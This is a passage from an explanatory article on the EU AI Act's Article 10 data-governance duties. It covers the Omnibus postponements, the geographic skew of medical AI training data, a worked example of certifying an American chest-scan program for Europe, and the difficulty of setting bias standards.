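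The Omnibus extended this permission to the makers and users of other AI systems. A chatbot company may collect sensitive data to look for bias under the same conditions, but Article 4a does not require it to do so. The permission already applies, so that makers of high-risk systems can prepare before their duties begin. The surrounding rules may still change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in August 2026 that separate amendments to data protection law were under negotiation.

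### Which systems, and from when

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. The Act lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, biometric identification and police assessments of whether someone will commit a crime. Medical devices are the main example of such a product here. The European Commission explains that an AI system in a medical device is always high-risk if product law requires an outside body to assess it.

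A general chatbot is not usually sold for any of these purposes. The Spanish government guide *Data and its governance in the European Regulation on Artificial Intelligence*, published by datos.gob.es, puts chatbots in the "limited risk" group, where the main duty is to disclose the use of AI. The models behind them have separate rules, because the text the Council of the EU published in 2024 treats a model as a component rather than a complete system.

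A company that turns a chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants takes on the duties of a high-risk provider, including those in Article 10. The chatbot's maker must give the company information and technical access unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Even with this help, the company may struggle to describe trillions of words of web text that another company collected.

Most of the stereotypes that researchers have measured in chatbots and image generators are therefore outside the scope of Article 10. A model can give its fictional bankers Jewish backgrounds far too often without breaching Article 10. The article would apply to a recruitment tool sold in Europe that favoured high-caste surnames.

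The duties were to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when standards were ready, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. The European Law Institute had also argued for fixed dates in its *ELI Response Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus*, warning that uncertain dates would discourage companies from complying early.

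The duties do not apply to systems already on the market by those dates unless their makers significantly change the design. A company can keep selling new copies of an old system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

### Where medical data come from

Medical AI shows why the origin of data matters and how hard it can be to determine. In 2020 Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that the American patient groups used to train such systems came mainly from California, Massachusetts and New York. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* cites a count of 56 studies in which 34 states had no patients. An "American" dataset may therefore describe patients at a few large hospitals and provide little information about most of the country.

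The United States no longer supplies the most clinical AI models worldwide. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (2025) reviewed 390 studies and found that about 32% of the models came from China, Taiwan or Hong Kong, 22% from the EU and 18% from the United States. India and Pakistan together supplied 2%, and Africa had no category of its own. About 84% of the studies did not report patients' ethnicity, compared with 44% of the American studies.

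*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (2026) looked at the patients in studies of more developed systems. Of 164 studies that gave a location, 29% drew their patients from China and 19% from the United States, mostly from affluent areas, and none drew patients from a low-income country. The data used to train the systems could have come from different places than these patients.

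Buyers often cannot check whether a system's training data fit the place where they will use it. *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Reporting in Ophthalmology*, a review of AI for eye care, found information about training data for 27 of 37 studies, but only seven of those gave the patients' average age and only seven gave their sex. A maker whose records were no more complete would have trouble meeting Article 10.

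### Selling an American chest-scan program in Europe

*A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* describes programs that look for problems such as lung nodules and broken ribs. American radiologists trained them on about 40,000 studies from the United States. The test data were also American and contained no information on ethnicity, yet the paper describes them as "deemed free from ethnicity bias".

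The table shows what Article 10 would involve for a company that wants to start selling a program like this in the EU after August 2028, as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

| Requirement | Work for the maker |
|---|---|
| Origin of the data | Record which hospitals and states supplied the scans, and why the hospitals first took them |
| Labels and assumptions | Explain how radiologists labelled the scans and why their reading counts as the right diagnosis |
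| Representative data | Compare the patients' age, sex and illnesses with those of the European patients who will have the scans |
| Setting of use | Look for differences in equipment, routines and local diseases, and include European scans in the tests |
| Bias | Compare error rates between groups and correct harmful differences |
| Gaps | List the groups with too few scans and add more, or find another solution |

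Differences between places can matter even when a program is equally good at reading scans in both. The nodule program was set to find 50% of nodules and to clear 98% of scans without one. The share of its alarms that are correct is

(0.50 × *r*) ÷ [0.50 × *r* + 0.02 × (1 − *r*)]

where *r* is the share of scans that show a nodule. If *r* is 10% in the American hospitals, 74% of alarms are correct. If it is 2% in a European screening programme, only 34% are, and doctors there would spend most of their time on false alarms. More training scans would not necessarily fix this. The maker might need to change the alarm threshold or warn users.

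Other differences do call for new data. Tuberculosis, for example, is far more common in Romania than in the United States, and the scars it leaves can look like other nodules. A program trained on few scans showing such scars may misclassify them, and adding Romanian scans to its training data should help.

Testing also takes many scans. With 100 scans that show nodules, the maker could measure a detection rate of 50% only to within about 10 percentage points either way. With 400, the margin falls to about 5 points, but if 2% of patients have nodules, finding 400 takes about 20,000 scans. Measuring the rate as precisely for a minority that makes up 5% of patients would take about 400,000 scans, unless the maker could search directly for scans of minority patients with nodules.

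The maker could not simply declare the data free from ethnic bias. Article 4a would let it compare error rates by ethnicity, but this helps little where hospitals never recorded ethnicity. The ban on passing sensitive data to others could also make it harder for an outside laboratory to repeat the comparison.

If the program performs poorly for some patients, the maker can add scans and retrain it, or narrow its stated purpose, for instance by selling it only for adults in hospitals with certain scanners. Broad testing in the maker's home country is not enough if the program will be used abroad. The brain-scan tool in the *Intracranial Hemorrhage* study performed well on scans from 44 American states, an unusually broad range, but that result is weak evidence of how it would perform in Romania.

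A company outside the EU must appoint a representative there to deal with the authorities. For medical devices, the assessment of the data becomes part of the approval that existing law already requires. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for their documents. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people equally well, and it may limit parts of the AI Act, including Article 10, for those products.

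### Local data and local prejudice

Suppose a hospital instead buys a program that decides which patients need a second scan, trained on the hospital's own past decisions, so that the data fit the place of use as closely as possible. If the hospital's doctors sent immigrants for second scans less often than other patients with the same symptoms, the program will probably learn to do the same. It would benefit from the presumption in Article 42(1) but could still breach Article 10(2)'s duty to prevent bias.

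The same problem arises in recruitment. A tool trained on a European company's past hiring will be better at assessing local qualifications than one trained in California, but it may also learn that the company seldom hired Roma applicants. Replacing the data with other data from the same town would not help, because the pattern comes from the town's employers. The maker would have to look for the bias and correct it separately.

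The presumption therefore sensibly covers only whether the data fit the place of use. The risk in practice is that an assessor may be tempted to accept a record of the data's origin as evidence that the data have been checked for prejudice, because a maker can document origin much more easily than it can detect prejudice.

### Vague duties and late standards

Critics call Article 10 vague, with good reason. aai-institute's *Data Governance*, a guide for engineers, points out that the article lists some practices without fully defining data governance. The law also doesn't specify how many Romanian scans make a dataset "sufficiently representative", or how large a difference in error rates a maker may accept, so two assessors could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same program.

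A single number in the law would probably be worse than flexible wording, which lets the requirement vary with a system's purpose and risks. Four hundred scans with nodules might be enough to test one program, but far too few for another that looks for a rare disease in several groups. Flexible wording only works, however, if someone translates it into tests for each kind of system.

Cost is a more serious objection for small companies. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged that the burden of compliance was heavier than expected, partly because the standards were late. The calculation above suggests that checks on small minorities will be especially expensive. The best reply is that an untested program harms the patients whose illnesses it misses. Shared data could reduce the expense. Recital 68, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, points to the European health data space, which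 is meant to give developers and researchers secure access to health data. But the shared scans will still lack ethnicity records where hospitals never made them.

Harmonised standards are meant to make the duties measurable. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Davenport (2025), who headed the group responsible for two draft standards, described them in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. One covers how data is handled from collection to retirement, including labels and the independence of test data, and the other covers ways to assess and reduce bias.

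The hardest part, the section on measures of bias, was still unfinished in June 2025 and carried the note "help welcomed". The group was not writing a standard for the use of sensitive data. Davenport explained that such use was permitted but not required, and that the committee lacked the knowledge to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". A year later, the Omnibus still cited late standards as a reason for postponing the duties. It also requires the Commission to publish guidelines by August 2027 on combining the AI Act with product law, but these concern overlapping procedures more than measures of bias.

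The choice of measure will matter, as it did for gender bias in labelled photographs. A standard for chest-scan programs could set a maximum difference in detection rates between groups and a minimum rate for each, so that a program that performs equally badly for every group would not pass. A recruitment tool also needs another kind of test, such as comparing its scores for identical applications under German, Turkish and Roma surnames.
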